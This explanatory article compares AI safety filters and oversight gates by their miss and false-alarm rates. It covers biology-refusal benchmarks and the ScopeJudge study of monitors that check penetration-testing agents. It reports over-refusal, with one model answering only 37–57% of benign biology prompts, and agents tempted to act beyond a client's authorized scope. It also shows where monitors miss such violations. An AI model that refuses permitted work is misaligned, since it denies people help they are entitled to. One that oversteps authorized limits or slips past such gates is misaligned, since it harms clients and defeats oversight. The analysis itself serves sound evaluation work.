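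Whether a refusal is an error can depend on who is asking. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, sorts the 542 prompts in its BioTIER benchmark into three groups: biology that everyone should be able to ask about, riskier research that only verified scientists should get help with, and a narrow set of topics that models should restrict most tightly. A public assistant should refuse the second and third groups, but on a platform for verified scientists, refusing the second group is a false alarm.

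SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives scores for two models that make nearly opposite errors when the user is a member of the public.

| Early November 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 99% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | about 80% | 97–99% |

Opus 5.5's miss rate is about 19 percentage points lower and its false-alarm rate about 41 points higher. If 1 in 10,000 requests to a public assistant were hazardous, Opus 5.5 would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 22,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Many operators would consider a miss that much worse, because the worst misuse of biology could kill a great many people, while a student who is wrongly refused can look in a textbook.

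A platform that checks its users' identities should receive far fewer hazardous requests. If one request in a million were hazardous, the break-even ratio would be about 2.2 million. False alarms also do more damage there. Weidener and colleagues note that when an agent runs a chain of research steps, a refusal at any step ends the job. If a project needed answers to five questions like SecureBio's benign ones, and refusals were independent, Opus 5.5 would answer all five about 6% of the time and Grok 4.7 about 90%.

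These calculations use the public's definition of a hazard, so the platform would have to redo them. Opus 5.5's 99% includes refusals to help with research that verified scientists should get help with, and the 20% that Grok 4.7 didn't refuse may include requests that the platform wants answered. The operator needs separate results for each of the three groups, and may decide that the most dangerous group needs a limit on misses instead of a cost ratio.

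Providers can also change which errors a model makes for one group of users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service. It gives more detailed answers on sensitive research but still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. A platform that qualifies should test the less restricted version, since published scores for the ordinary one may not apply.

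Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter at first caught almost all biology questions, and that a later update cut these interventions by about 85%. Questions that triggered the filter went to an older model, Opus 5, so after a false alarm the user usually still got an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

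Changes to filters can quickly alter the comparison. Opus 5.5 answered 37% of SecureBio's benign prompts on October 29 and 57% a week later, while refusing about the same share of hazardous prompts. With Grok 4.7's rates held constant, that change would have lowered the break-even ratio for the public assistant from about 32,000 to 22,000. Grok 4.7 had also become more lenient since early October, when it refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts.

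### Agents hired to break in

Penetration testers attack a client's computer systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The client sets limits, such as which servers the testers may not attack. An agent doing this work routinely takes actions that would be crimes without permission, so a gate can't judge an action by how dangerous it looks.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as gates for such agents. The dataset contains 4,897 actions from 100 sessions, on tasks where the quickest way to reach the goal goes beyond the client's limits. Five professional penetration testers labelled every action, and the majority judged 7.7% of them to be violations. The paper recommends one gate for work where cost matters most and another for high-stakes work. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and share of actions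 stopped.

| | Cost-sensitive: GLM-5.2 | High-stakes: Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Information given to the gate | User's request and earlier actions | User's request only |
| Violations caught (recall) | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Alarms that are real (precision) | 50.1% | 38.6% |
| Actions stopped | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Price per 1,000 actions | $3.22 | $4.20 |

The high-stakes gate gains 7 points of recall and loses 11.5 points of precision. For every 1,000 actions, it catches about five more violations and raises about 49 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold applies to tasks designed to tempt the agent. If only 1% of actions were violations, a miss would have to be about 75 times as bad. GLM-5.2 has the higher F1 in both cases, by 0.64 to 0.55 on the benchmark's tasks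 and by about 0.19 to 0.13 at the 1% rate.

Opus 4.8 costs only 98 cents more per 1,000 actions than the other gate, but if each false alarm takes $3 of a reviewer's time, the 49 extra false alarms cost $147. A cost-sensitive buyer is therefore saving mostly on reviewers' time.

The two gates also have nearly equal ability, with a d′ of about 2.6 for GLM-5.2 and 2.7 for Opus 4.8, and differ mainly in strictness. A team that prefers GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, could try stricter instructions before switching. For teams that want an open model with high recall, Caldwell and colleagues instead suggest giving GLM-5.2 the full session record. But in that set-up it caught 86.2% of violations, slightly fewer than the cheaper version, though its false-alarm rate was also lower, at about 6.4%.

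The information given to the gate mattered more than the choice of model. When the models had only a general set of rules and the proposed action, seven of the eight caught less than 5% of violations. Adding the user's request, which states the client's limits, raised recall to between 60% and 94%. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 also received the earlier actions, its miss rate rose from 19% to 57% and its false-alarm rate fell from about 9% to 2.5%.

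### Which differences could guide a choice

| Comparison | Could chance explain it? | Use in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off or high | Easily | None without more harmful cases |
| Strict or lenient agents in BioSecBench-Refusal | Not at the extremes | Mostly a choice of how much to refuse |
| GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 in ScopeJudge | Probably not | Good, if the cost ratio is clearly above or below break-even |

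GLM-5.2 missed about 48 of ScopeJudge's roughly 377 violations, and Opus 4.8 missed about 22. Even if they missed none of the same ones, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 1%. The test treats every action as independent, but actions from the same session often resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Caldwell and colleagues also ran each gate only once. The penetration testers disagreed on about 12% of all actions, which is more actions than there were violations, so some of the apparent misses are debatable. A team that thinks a violation is about nine times as bad as a false alarm should rerun both gates on the published data and compare them session by session. A team that thinks a violation is 100 times as bad can reasonably choose Opus 4.8 now if its agents face a similar share of violations.

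BioSecBench-Refusal has only 46 hazards, so two agents must differ on at least six, or 13 percentage points, before the difference could pass the same test. Larger gaps are common in its results, but a buyer has to look at both refusal rates to tell whether a gap comes from ability or only from strictness.

SteerBench-Work can also guide some choices, though not the one between the tied settings. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-nano raised 45 false alarms and gpt-5.4-mini raised 7, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Nano had no misses and mini had three, but that difference could easily be luck. A deployer who chose nano would therefore accept a clear increase in interrupted work for an uncertain gain in safety. At the measured rates, with 1% of actions unauthorized, choosing nano would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm.
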